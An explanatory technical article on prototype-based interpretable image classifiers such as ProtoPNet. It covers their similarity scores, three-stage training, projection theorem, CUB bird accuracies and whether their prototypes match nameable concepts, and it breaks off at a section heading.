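# Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet and prototypes that match no nameable concept

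## Explaining a classification by comparison with examples

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with examples learned in training, and presents those comparisons as the reason for its answer. Given a photograph of a small brown bird, it might return "clay-colored sparrow" and show one training photograph with a similar head and another with similar wing bars. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built it to recognize bird species and car models, and described it in *This Looks Like That*. It is still the reference design, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) takes its scheme as a starting point. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on networks of this family, 42 of them about images.

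A prototype network's explanation is only useful if a person can tell what each prototype stands for, and often nobody can. A prototype may be vague, mix several things, repeat another prototype, or, in a bird classifier, show the branch instead of the bird.

### One photograph inside a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set, in this case one of 200 bird species. The sparrow photograph is stored as 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Hardly any of these numbers means much alone, since most of them change if the bird moves slightly to the left. So the classifier first passes the photograph through a backbone, a network of many layers that has usually been trained beforehand on a large general collection of photographs. ProtoPNet's backbone turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, each holding a list of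 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list is called a latent patch. The patch at the upper right of the grid corresponds to the upper right of the photograph, where the sparrow's head is, but only loosely, because the backbone's layers mix in information from the surroundings.

Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 128 numbers fix a point in a 128-dimensional space, called the feature space. Training adjusts the backbone's weights so that patches that count toward the same species end up near one another. If all goes well, the heads of clay-colored sparrows gather in one region and the heads of Brewer's sparrows, a similar-looking species, in another. A prototype is also a point in this space, and the network measures a patch's similarity to it by how close the two points are. No one assigns a meaning such as "beak" or "brown" to any of the coordinates.

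### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

Most methods for explaining a neural network are called post-hoc because they explain a network that has already been trained for accuracy alone. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that mattered most for the network's answer.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this approach has an unavoidable flaw. An explanation of a black box is a second model that approximates the first. If it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even if the two models' predictions agree almost perfectly, they may rely on different factors. For example, suppose a black box predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the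 data. An explanation model could reproduce its predictions well by using race, which the black box does not use.

Saliency maps have a different weakness: they show which parts of an image the network used, but not how it used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same.

The alternative is a model whose own computation serves as the explanation. If the score for "clay-colored sparrow" is a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes, then listing those similarities and weights shows how the model calculated the score. The explanation doesn't rely on a second model that could misrepresent the first. This was the main reason for thinking prototype networks more trustworthy than saliency maps applied to an ordinary classifier.

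The argument is good, but it applies only to the steps after the backbone, which is as opaque as any other network's backbone. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of open problems in the field, acknowledges this but notes that a person who can't follow the route from pixels to features may still be able to check by eye that the network found the right feature. Much then depends on that check, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the computation and still be uninformative if its terms are points in a space that nobody can interpret.

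### Reasoning from past cases

Prototype networks draw on an idea older than deep learning called case-based reasoning, the practice of solving new problems by using known solutions to similar ones. An ornithologist does this when she identifies a bird by comparing its markings with those of species she knows. The simplest computer version, nearest-neighbor classification, searches the whole training set for the few cases most like the new one and takes a majority vote. This is slow when the training set is large, and the nearest cases may not be typical of their class. Prototype methods compare new inputs only with a small set of typical cases.

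In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built comparison with examples into a neural network, the direct forerunner of ProtoPNet. Its prototypes stand for whole images. The network contains an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder redraws the image from that list. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network measured the squared distance from this list to each of 15 prototypes and turned weighted sums of the distances into a probability for each digit. Each prototype was also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder could draw it as an image.

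Nothing so far forces a prototype to look like a digit. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network on four terms at once: classification error, the autoencoder's redrawing error, and two terms that tie prototypes to data,

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\|\mathbf{p}_j-f(\mathbf{x}_i)\|_2^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|f(\mathbf{x}_i)-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the code of training image $i$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$ is prototype $j$, with $n$ images and $m$ prototypes. A small $R_1$ means that every prototype lies close to some real image, and a small $R_2$ means that every image has some prototype nearby. In a test on computer-drawn cars seen from 11 angles, removing $R_1$ produced prototypes that no longer looked like real images, while removing $R_2$ produced several similar prototypes and left part of the data unrepresented.

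The network lost little accuracy. It scored 99.22% on digits, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size, and 93.5% on the cars, against 94.2%. The drawings could also be informative: all the car prototypes had the same average color, which fits a task where only the viewing angle matters. For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes were all sixes in slightly different handwriting, and the network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%.

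One of the 15 digit prototypes looks like a 2 but is more strongly associated with 7 and 8. In this network, a negative weight means that distance from the prototype counts against a class, and most prototypes have their most negative weight on the digit they resemble. This one has a weight of −2.69 for 2, but −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. Li and colleagues reasonably interpret it as a prototype shared by all three classes, noting that the drawing would look like a 7 without its tail. Still, a user who assumed from the drawing that the prototype stood for 2 would misunderstand what it does, even though digit images are among the easiest image data.

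Chen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the earlier one, report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images when the training data are natural photographs, which leaves the user with nothing recognizable to compare. Comparing whole images also misses resemblances between parts. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a strawberry cheesecake recipe resembles a plain cheesecake recipe in one part and a strawberry pancake recipe in another. ProtoPNet addresses both problems by using prototypes that stand for parts and by replacing the decoder with projection, a training step that replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch of a real training photograph, so there is always a picture to show.

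### What the makers of ProtoPNet set out to do

Chen and colleagues wanted interpretability that matches how people describe their own thinking when they classify images. For example, a birdwatcher points to a bird's head and wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumor with typical ones. Chen and colleagues described the reasoning of their network, ProtoPNet, as "qualitatively similar" to these explanations. They also wanted to keep the accuracy of ordinary networks, and when classifying birds, ProtoPNet came within 3.5 percentage points of the same backbones without a prototype layer.

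Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they did not measure whether single units of their network match labeled human concepts. An existing method tests this by computing how far the image regions where a unit responds strongly overlap with regions that people have labeled. The standard dataset for this test, Broden, has labels suited to scenes and everyday objects, and Chen and colleagues judged that it might lack the fine details that distinguish one sparrow from another. They therefore examined the network's reasoning process instead.

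"This Looks Like That", the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, gives examples of prototypes with a recognizable meaning. The image patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. According to the paper, a prototype's nearest patches generally share a meaning, and most prototypes whose nearest training patches come from mixed classes show background and can be pruned automatically. The claim about shared meaning may be true, but the paper gives no count to support it. The paper's comparison with human reasoning relies heavily on this claim, because a birdwatcher who points at a wing bar knows that it is a wing bar.

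### Concepts that people can name

A nameable concept is a property or part that people have a word or short phrase for and whose presence they largely agree on. "Red beak" and "striped wing" are nameable concepts, but "the thing these nine patches have in common" is not. *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) uses a looser definition, which counts an attribute as nameable if some word describes it, even if different people would choose different words, but an explanation meant for many readers needs more agreement than that.

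The boundary is blurred, and in several ways:

- People may have a word but not share it. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* records how often people give an object the same name. The figure is 100% for a banana and 60% for an ashtray, with a mean of about 88%.
- One word may cover several visual properties. "Open", said of a shoe, can mean open at the toe or open at the heel, and *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (2015) found that people fall into "schools of thought" over such words.
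- People may see a difference and have no word for it. For *PACO* (2023), a dataset of object parts and attributes, annotators described how pairs of objects differ. More than half of the differences in shape involved something they could not name, and the makers dropped shape from their list of attributes.
- Parts nest inside parts. A barb belongs to a feather, a feather to a wing and a wing to a bird, and as Elhadri and colleagues note, researchers have not agreed which level a prototype should aim for.

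Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words*, found that people learn categories more easily when the distinguishing features are easy to name. In a related experiment, *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), adults learned categories much better when they were built on colors like red than on colors like mauve, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.06). Children aged four to six showed a smaller gain (d = 0.57). A user who cannot name what a prototype stands for will probably find it harder to form a rule about what the network does, and so harder to notice when the rule is bad.

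There is no reason to expect a classifier to find nameable concepts unprompted. Years before ProtoPNet, Parikh and Grauman observed that being nameable and being useful for telling classes apart "appear to be at odds." A learning algorithm can find any number of splits in feature space that separate the classes, and none is guaranteed to match a trait people have a word for. This observation applies to ProtoPNet because it learns its prototypes from species labels alone.

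### What has to hold for the explanation to work

Suppose the network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like the head in a prototype. For this explanation to be informative, a person must be able to tell from the prototype's picture that it stands for the striped crown rather than for brownness or a blurred background. A patch that the network scores as highly similar must also look similar to her in the same respect. The picture must show what the network used, because a box drawn around the head misleads if the score came from the twig underneath. Finally, the weighted sum of the similarity scores must determine the classification.

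The design guarantees only the last of these, which Rudin's argument establishes, since the final score really is that sum. The others depend on training and can fail separately. A prototype that everybody would call a red crown is no help if it also activates on red berries, and an accurate picture of a prototype is no help if the prototype has no meaning. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the problem to learning without supervision. Training doesn't specify what a prototype should mean, so prototypes have human meaning only where it happens to coincide with what separates the classes.

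### The birds on which most of this work rests

Researchers have tested these conditions mostly on one dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, about 60 for most species. Some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, and the makers' 2011 baseline identified the species correctly in 10.3% of uncropped photographs.

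For prototype research, the dataset's annotations matter more than its species. Five online workers marked the position of each of 15 body parts in every photograph, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. Workers also labeled 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of which describe the color, pattern or shape of a particular part, such as a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. ProtoPNet doesn't use these annotations in training, so later researchers have used the part positions as an independent check on whether a prototype matches the same body part from one bird to the next.

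Some cautions apply to nearly every CUB result. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its photographs overlap with ImageNet, on which most backbones are first trained, so a network may have been trained on some of the test photographs. Wah and colleagues warn that part and attribute labels are more error-prone and subjective than species labels. The part marks also show only where a prototype lands. A prototype that falls on the beak in every photograph passes a check based on these marks, but it may be responding to the beak's color, its shape, or some feature of beaks that has no name.

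## How ProtoPNet learns prototypes and classifies with them

ProtoPNet has three components: a backbone that turns a photograph into a grid of latent patches, a prototype layer that compares those patches with stored prototypes, and a final layer that adds up the results. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) defines the whole family this way and leaves only the prototype layer's similarity measure open. The bird classifier has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so it stores 2,000 prototypes, each a list of numbers as long as a latent patch.

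### From photograph to similarity scores

Chen and colleagues built their backbones from standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet and added two small layers on top. The second layer ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so each of the 49 latent patches is a point whose coordinates all lie in that range. Each point has 128 coordinates in the smallest version.

The prototype layer takes one prototype $\mathbf{p}$ and one patch $\mathbf{z}$, subtracts them coordinate by coordinate, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is the squared distance $d^2=\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|_2^2$. It then turns the distance into a similarity score,

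$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when patch and prototype coincide. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the scores run as follows:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The similarity score changes steeply with distance near zero and barely changes far away. Between squared distances of 0.1 and 0.001, each tenfold decrease adds about 2.2 points, whereas beyond a squared distance of 1 the score can fall by less than one more point. One very close match can therefore outweigh several fair ones. For example, a patch at 0.001 contributes more than two patches at 0.1 combined.

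The 49 scores of one prototype form its activation map, which is also used to make the picture shown to users. To classify the image, the network keeps only the largest of the 49 scores. The bird's head can therefore be anywhere in the frame, but two wing bars count no more than one, and the network does not register whether the matched head is above the matched wing. Elhadri and colleagues list both limits for this family of networks, which cannot count a prototype's occurrences or capture relations between prototypes. Because there is always a largest score, a prototype of a gull's feet has a best match even in a photograph that hides the feet, and the design relies on that match scoring low.

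### The clay-colored sparrow, worked through

Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. The patch at the upper right, where the head is, has a score of 3.954 with a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head. The best score with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head is 1.447. Solving the formula for the distance gives

$$d^2=\frac{1-\varepsilon e^{s}}{e^{s}-1},$$

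or about 0.019 for the clay-colored sparrow and 0.31 for the Brewer's. If each patch has 128 coordinates, the typical difference per coordinate is about 0.012 in one case and 0.05 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. In absolute terms the patch lies close to both prototypes, and the network's preference comes from small differences in numbers that mean nothing individually.

The final layer gives every species $k$ a total, known as a logit, by weighting the scores and adding them: $\ell_k=\sum_j w_{kj}s_j$. At the start of training the weight is 1 if prototype $j$ belongs to species $k$ and −0.5 if it belongs to another species. In a toy version with just these two species and one prototype each,

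$$\ell_{\text{clay}}=3.954-0.5\times1.447\approx3.23,\qquad \ell_{\text{Brewer's}}=1.447-0.5\times3.954\approx-0.53 .$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$P(\text{clay})=\frac{e^{3.23}}{e^{3.23}+e^{-0.53}}\approx0.98 .$$

The real network does the same with 200 logits and 2,000 scores. In another of the paper's examples, a red-bellied woodpecker, the first of the species' ten prototypes matches the bird's head with a score of 6.499, and the second matches its wing with a score of 4.392. All ten prototypes' scores count toward the woodpecker's total.

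The negative weights matter less than they seem to. Write $S_k$ for the summed scores of species $k$'s own prototypes and $T$ for the sum over all 2,000. Then

$$\ell_k=S_k-0.5\,(T-S_k)=1.5\,S_k-0.5\,T .$$

Since $T$ is the same for every species, and softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, the weights of −0.5 only increase the differences between species' logits by half. The model predicts the species whose own ten prototypes have the highest total score. Anyone can check the addition, so this decision rule is about as transparent as a neural network's can be.

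### Training in three stages

Before training, the prototypes are arbitrary points. Chen and colleagues turn them into pieces of birds in three stages, which they may repeat.

**Shaping the feature space.** The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, with the final layer frozen at 1 and −0.5. It minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}.$$

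The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species of training image $i$, so it is large when the network is confidently wrong. The other terms are the cluster cost and the separation cost:

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\mathbf{p}_j\in\mathbf{P}_{y_i}}\ \min_{\mathbf{z}\in f(\mathbf{x}_i)}\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2,\qquad
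\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\mathbf{p}_j\notin\mathbf{P}_{y_i}}\ \min_{\mathbf{z}\in f(\mathbf{x}_i)}\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathbf{P}_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the image's own species, and $\mathbf{z}$ runs over the image's 49 patches. The cluster cost takes the squared distance between the closest pair of a patch and an own-species prototype in each image, then averages these distances over all images. Minimizing it pulls each pair together. The separation cost does the same with prototypes of other species, but its minus sign means that minimizing it pushes each pair apart. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) gives ProtoPNet's settings as $\lambda_1=0.8$ and $\lambda_2=0.08$, so the cluster cost has ten times the weight of the separation cost.

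**Projection.** After the first stage a prototype is still only a point, and it need not coincide with any patch of any photograph. The second stage moves it to the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its own species:

$$\mathbf{p}_j^{\text{new}}=\underset{\mathbf{z}\,\in\,C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \big\|\mathbf{p}_j^{\text{old}}-\mathbf{z}\big\|_2 .$$

Here $C$ is the set of all patches in those photographs. With about 30 training photographs per species and 49 patches per photograph, there are roughly 1,500 candidates. From then on, the prototype is the code of an actual patch from a training photograph.

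**Refitting the final layer.** The third stage freezes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts only the weights, by minimizing

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda\sum_{k}\sum_{j:\,\mathbf{p}_j\notin\mathbf{P}_k}|w_{kj}| .$$

The penalty pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes from −0.5 toward zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations by elimination, in which a bird counts as one species because it lacks the marks of another. In the toy example, weights of 1 and 0 would lower the sparrow's probability from 0.98 to 0.92. The original objective penalizes nonzero weights to other species' prototypes but doesn't forbid negative ones, although Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive.

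*Beyond $L_2$* used this kind of schedule to train several networks of the ProtoPNet family for 30 to 100 passes through the data, with the backbone frozen during a warm-up and periodic projections interrupting the main training. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such schedules because the prototypes are points in a space that keeps shifting as the backbone learns. It also objects that someone has to balance the extra loss terms by hand for each dataset.

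### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection could do damage. If it moves a prototype far, the scores change, and perhaps the predicted species too. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about this. It concerns a photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection, and it assumes that:

- each prototype's nearest patch in the photograph is the same before and after projection;
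- every prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch, and each prototype of the correct species has a patch within a distance of $\sqrt{1-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is some number between 0 and 1 that also fixes how small the fraction must be;
- every species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$;
- the final weights are 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others.

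Then the correct species' logit falls, and any other species' logit rises, by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big).$$

If the top logit leads the next by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$, the prediction can't change.

The network has weights of −0.5 when it first reaches projection, which appears to conflict with the assumption about the weights, but it predicts the species with the highest $S_k$ either way. The size of the bound is a bigger problem. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ lies between 2 and 2.25 for every permitted $\delta$, so with ten prototypes per species, $2\Delta_{\max}$ is always more than $20\log2\approx13.9$. A lead of 13.9 means the network assigns its answer more than a million times the probability of the runner-up.

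The same assumptions would support a tighter bound. A score for the correct species can fall only if projection moves the prototype away from the patch, and the conditions then limit the fall to $\log(1+\delta)$ per prototype. They similarly limit the rise for a wrong species to $\log(2-\delta)$. Adding these limits over each species' prototypes gives a required lead of $\Delta_{\max}$, which is half as much but still means odds of about a thousand to one.

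Some photographs surely reach a lead of 13.9, which averages 1.4 points over each of ten prototypes. The sparrow's head prototype alone leads the Brewer's by 2.5. But the other conditions are also strict. The most lenient choice of $\delta$, about 0.44, lets a prototype move by about a fifth of its distance from the photograph's patch, so closer matches allow less movement. If that distance were 0.14 before projection, as it is for the sparrow's head in the finished network, the prototype could move by only 0.03. The theorem also requires each of the ten prototypes to have a patch within 0.75, and a photograph may not meet this condition if the bird's wing is hidden.

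So the theorem gives no guarantee when the top classes score almost equally, which is common in a dataset with nearly indistinguishable species. Chen and colleagues present it only as "some theoretical understanding" of projection. The better evidence that projection is harmless is that the finished networks, with projected prototypes and refitted weights, classify well.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees that the predicted species stays the same, not that the prototype keeps its meaning. Suppose a prototype settles between head patches and wing patches, and projection moves it a short way to a wing patch. The prediction would stay the same and the user would see a wing, although the prototype still responds to heads. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the field's existing theory covers only the properties of prototypes after projection.

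### What the objective rewards

Chen and colleagues say the first stage aims to learn a feature space where important patches cluster around "semantically similar prototypes", but no term in the formulas measures semantic similarity.

The cross-entropy loss falls whenever the model gives the correct species a higher probability. Any feature that reliably distinguishes the species can therefore lower the loss, such as a striped crown, a texture too fine for anyone to have named, or the reeds where people usually photograph it.

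The cluster cost is low if every photograph has one patch near one prototype of its species. That patch can show a different part of the bird in each photograph. A prototype that matches heads in half the photographs and wings in the other half can achieve as low a cost as one that matches only heads, as long as the backbone puts both kinds of patch near the same point. The backbone can learn to do this because it trains at the same time as the prototypes. The cost also does not reward differences among a species' ten prototypes.

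The separation cost discourages prototypes from matching many nameable concepts. Birdwatchers have a phrase for a blue belly partly because many birds have one, but a prototype for a blue belly would lie close to patches from every other blue-bellied species, making the separation cost high. Training lowers it by moving the prototype toward something that only its own species has, which may be a blend of shade, texture and outline with no short name. Chen and colleagues intend this exclusivity, which helps the network tell species apart. But people describe different species with many of the same words, and later networks, including ProtoPool and PIP-Net, let classes share prototypes.

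Projection guarantees that each prototype corresponds to a patch from a real training image, but that patch could show an out-of-focus twig. The penalty in the third stage affects only the last-layer weights, so it doesn't change what the prototypes show.

In the first stage, the loss depends on the photographs only through their species labels and the distances between patches and prototypes. Two networks with identical distances would therefore have the same loss, even if a prototype responded to striped crowns in one network and to a crown together with a strip of sky behind it in the other. So a low loss is no evidence that anyone could name the prototypes.

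Training may still push ProtoPNet indirectly toward nameable concepts. Ornithologists named the traits by which species differ, so a network trained to tell species apart should often learn those traits. Pretraining on photographs of everyday objects may also make whole parts easier to represent than arbitrary fragments. Chen and colleagues give examples that support this. The three prototypes nearest to a Florida jay image were all wings and matched its wing, and the three nearest to a cardinal image were all heads and matched its head. But these are single cases, and they show only where the prototypes matched, not which feature of the wing or head produced the score.

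The OPAL network, by Carretero and colleagues, is a useful test of how much the extra terms contribute because it drops the cluster cost, the separation cost and projection. Its prototypes are coordinate axes, five per species, chosen before training and never changed. The backbone alone learns to produce patches that line up with the right axes. The network identified 85.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same backbone without prototypes. Although axes chosen in advance don't represent particular body parts, Carretero and colleagues report that individual prototypes often matched the same part across photographs, such as the ears of Abyssinian cats or the eyes of Maltese dogs.

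Recognizable parts can emerge without any loss term that rewards them, which supports the objection. But whether they do depends on the backbone, the data and chance. Elhadri and colleagues report that randomness in training leads repeated runs to markedly different prototypes. The prototypes from some runs may well be nameable, but the training objective does not favor them.

### Accuracy from 2019 to 2026

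The accuracies in the 2019 conference version of the ProtoPNet paper are now mainly of historical interest. On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet did slightly better than the same backbone without prototypes in two of six comparisons. It scored 76.1% against 74.6% with VGG-16, and 78.0% against 75.1% with VGG-19. With the four newer backbones, it did worse by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest drop was with ResNet-152, from 81.5% to 78.0%.

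Chen and colleagues also combined networks by adding their logits. Three networks together reached 84.8% on cropped photographs, about the level of the best ordinary models trained on such crops. The combined model keeps the same form of explanation but has 30 prototypes per species. Accuracy was considerably lower on full photographs, where single networks scored 72.7% to 75.7% and a combination of three reached 80.8%. The best ordinary model in the paper's comparison reached 86.5% on full photographs. On photographs of 196 car models, a combination reached 91.4%.

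Recent networks do better, in large part because of better backbones. Many now use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small tiles and lets every tile exchange information with all the others. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) describes a method that, with two transformer backbones of this kind, beat earlier prototype networks by 0.16 and 2.39 percentage points. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, compared that method with several others and with their own IsoPartFormer, which divides the bird into parts, encodes each part separately and compares it with a learned prototype for that part. These are some of the accuracies on CUB from 2026:

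| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | *Beyond $L_2$* |
| ProtoPNet, transformer backbone | 82.9% | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 83.9% | *Beyond $L_2$* |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| OPAL | 85.6% | Carretero and colleagues |
| TesNet | 86.8% | *Beyond $L_2$* |
| Non-parametric part prototypes | 89.2% | Tomczyk and colleagues |
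| IsoPartFormer | 91.9% | Tomczyk and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the networks use different backbones and their makers prepared the photographs differently. IsoPartFormer's best result comes from a very large backbone; with a smaller one it scored 90.7%. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2%, the same figure the 2019 paper reports for ResNet-34, beside networks with a newer backbone. Much of the apparent progress since ProtoPNet may therefore come from better backbones.

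Newer designs don't always score higher. In a comparison in *Diverse by Design* (2026), a network built to make prototypes differ from one another reached 81.6%, while ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes after training, reached 74.4%.

Still, there is now less reason for the old worry that prototypes reduce accuracy. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL with nine backbones on five datasets, and it was at least as accurate as the plain backbone in 39 of 45 cases. In the other six, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

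The network can classify accurately while relying on information from outside the parts it displays. When Tomczyk and colleagues encoded each displayed region with the rest of the photograph removed, the accuracy of their transformer-based ProtoPNet dropped from 82.9% to 42.6%, because its patches had carried information from all over the image. Retraining under the same restriction raised accuracy only to 54.3%.

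### Other measures of similarity

Most changes to the prototype layer concern the similarity score. The commonest alternative to ProtoPNet's distance is cosine similarity,

$$s_{\cos}=\frac{\mathbf{z}^{\top}\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{z}\|_2\,\|\mathbf{p}\|_2},$$

the cosine of the angle between patch and prototype, seen as arrows from the origin. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of the arrows plays no role, so in effect all patches and prototypes lie on the surface of a sphere. For arrows of length 1, $\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|_2^2=2-2s_{\cos}$, so distance and cosine rank patches identically. Cosine similarity differs in that it ignores length and in that a near-perfect match can never score more than 1, whereas ProtoPNet's logarithm gives it up to 9.2.

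Another option is to give each prototype a width. A Gaussian prototype has a center $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, which sets how far its cloud of typical patches extends in each direction. Its score is the probability density at the patch,

$$s_{\text{Gauss}}=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\Big),$$

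where $D$ is the number of coordinates. A wide prototype can respond to patches some way off, and a narrow one only to near-copies of its center. This suits the fact that some features vary more than others from bird to bird.

Other designs make the scores depend on one another. In PIP-Net, each coordinate of a patch is the score of one prototype, and a softmax makes the scores at each position add up to 1, so one prototype's score can rise only if others fall. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average score over the image from its maximum, so a prototype that responds weakly everywhere, for example to sky, scores close to zero.

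Li, Rudolf and colleagues compared several ways of measuring similarity to prototypes in otherwise similar networks. With the DenseNet-121 backbone, accuracy on CUB was 33.6% for ProtoPNet's Euclidean distance, 45.9% for Gaussian prototypes and 68.7% for cosine similarity. Without prototypes, it was 75.5%. They suggest that distance becomes meaningless in high-dimensional spaces, where all points are far apart. They also found that distance-based and Gaussian prototypes failed to learn on a transformer backbone, and conjecture that transformer features lie close to a sphere.

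The ranking may be right, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Chen and colleagues got 80.2% with the same distance and backbone, on cropped photographs. Tomczyk and colleagues got 84.0% with ProtoPFormer, which Li, Rudolf and colleagues themselves classify as Euclidean, on a transformer. The 33.6% probably reflects the training set-up as much as the measure. In *Beyond $L_2$*, the cosine-based TesNet beats the Euclidean ProtoPNet by about three percentage points on birds and four on cats and dogs, but loses by one on flowers. TesNet also differs from ProtoPNet in other ways, so these gaps aren't due to cosine alone. *Beyond $L_2$* nonetheless credits cosine similarity, in a footnote, as the main factor in the family's best accuracies, citing work on ProtoPNeXt, a revised ProtoPNet.

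Li, Rudolf and colleagues propose HyperPG, which also compares directions on the sphere but gives each prototype a width. Each prototype has an anchor direction $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, a preferred cosine similarity $\mu$ to that anchor and a tolerance $\sigma$, which sets the width. The score is a bell curve over the cosine, cut off at −1 and 1, with its peak at $\mu$. HyperPG was the most accurate measure in their bird tests, with 70.7% on DenseNet-121 and 74.3% on ResNet-50.

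If $\mu$ is 1, HyperPG works like an ordinary cosine prototype with an adjustable width. For smaller values, the highest-scoring patches form a ring around the anchor, all at the same angle from it. HyperPG's designers value this flexibility because one prototype can then cover what would otherwise take many. But two patches on opposite sides of the ring can both get the top score while lying far from each other and from the anchor, and a user may find nothing in common between them.

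## When the network's similarity is not what people see as similar

ProtoPNet's similarity score measures closeness in feature space, but a user will naturally take a high score to mean that two patches look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if two patches get a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person.

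Their argument starts from how people use such comparisons. If a birdwatcher tells a friend that one bird's head looks like another's, the friend learns something only if she sees the same resemblance for the same reason. If a network based the comparison on something else, she would have to look for it in the feature vectors, which nobody can interpret.

No network can meet the condition literally, because similarity comes in degrees and people disagree about it. But users rely on both halves of it. They expect patches with a high similarity score to look similar, and if the network rejects "Brewer's sparrow" because the heads match poorly, they expect the heads to look different.

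### Why closeness in feature space guarantees neither half

A backbone discards most of what is in a photograph, so different patches can end up at the same point in its feature space. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the gap between human and machine similarity to this in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*. Training can encourage the overlap. Male ruby-throated hummingbirds have red throats and females have white ones, but both carry the same species label, so the network can lower its loss by moving its representations of the two throats closer together.

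The other half fails because nothing in ProtoPNet's training limits how far a small change to a photograph can move its patches in feature space. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large one in feature space. If each of a photograph's 150,000 or so pixel values changes slightly in the right direction, the effects add up, and two photographs that nobody can tell apart may lie far apart in that space.

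Even for a simple property such as color, a network's measure of similarity differs from what people see. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared the colors that current backbones place close together with the colors that people cannot distinguish. The two sets often extended in similar directions around a reference color but typically differed in size and boundaries.

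### A head prototype that matches a stomach

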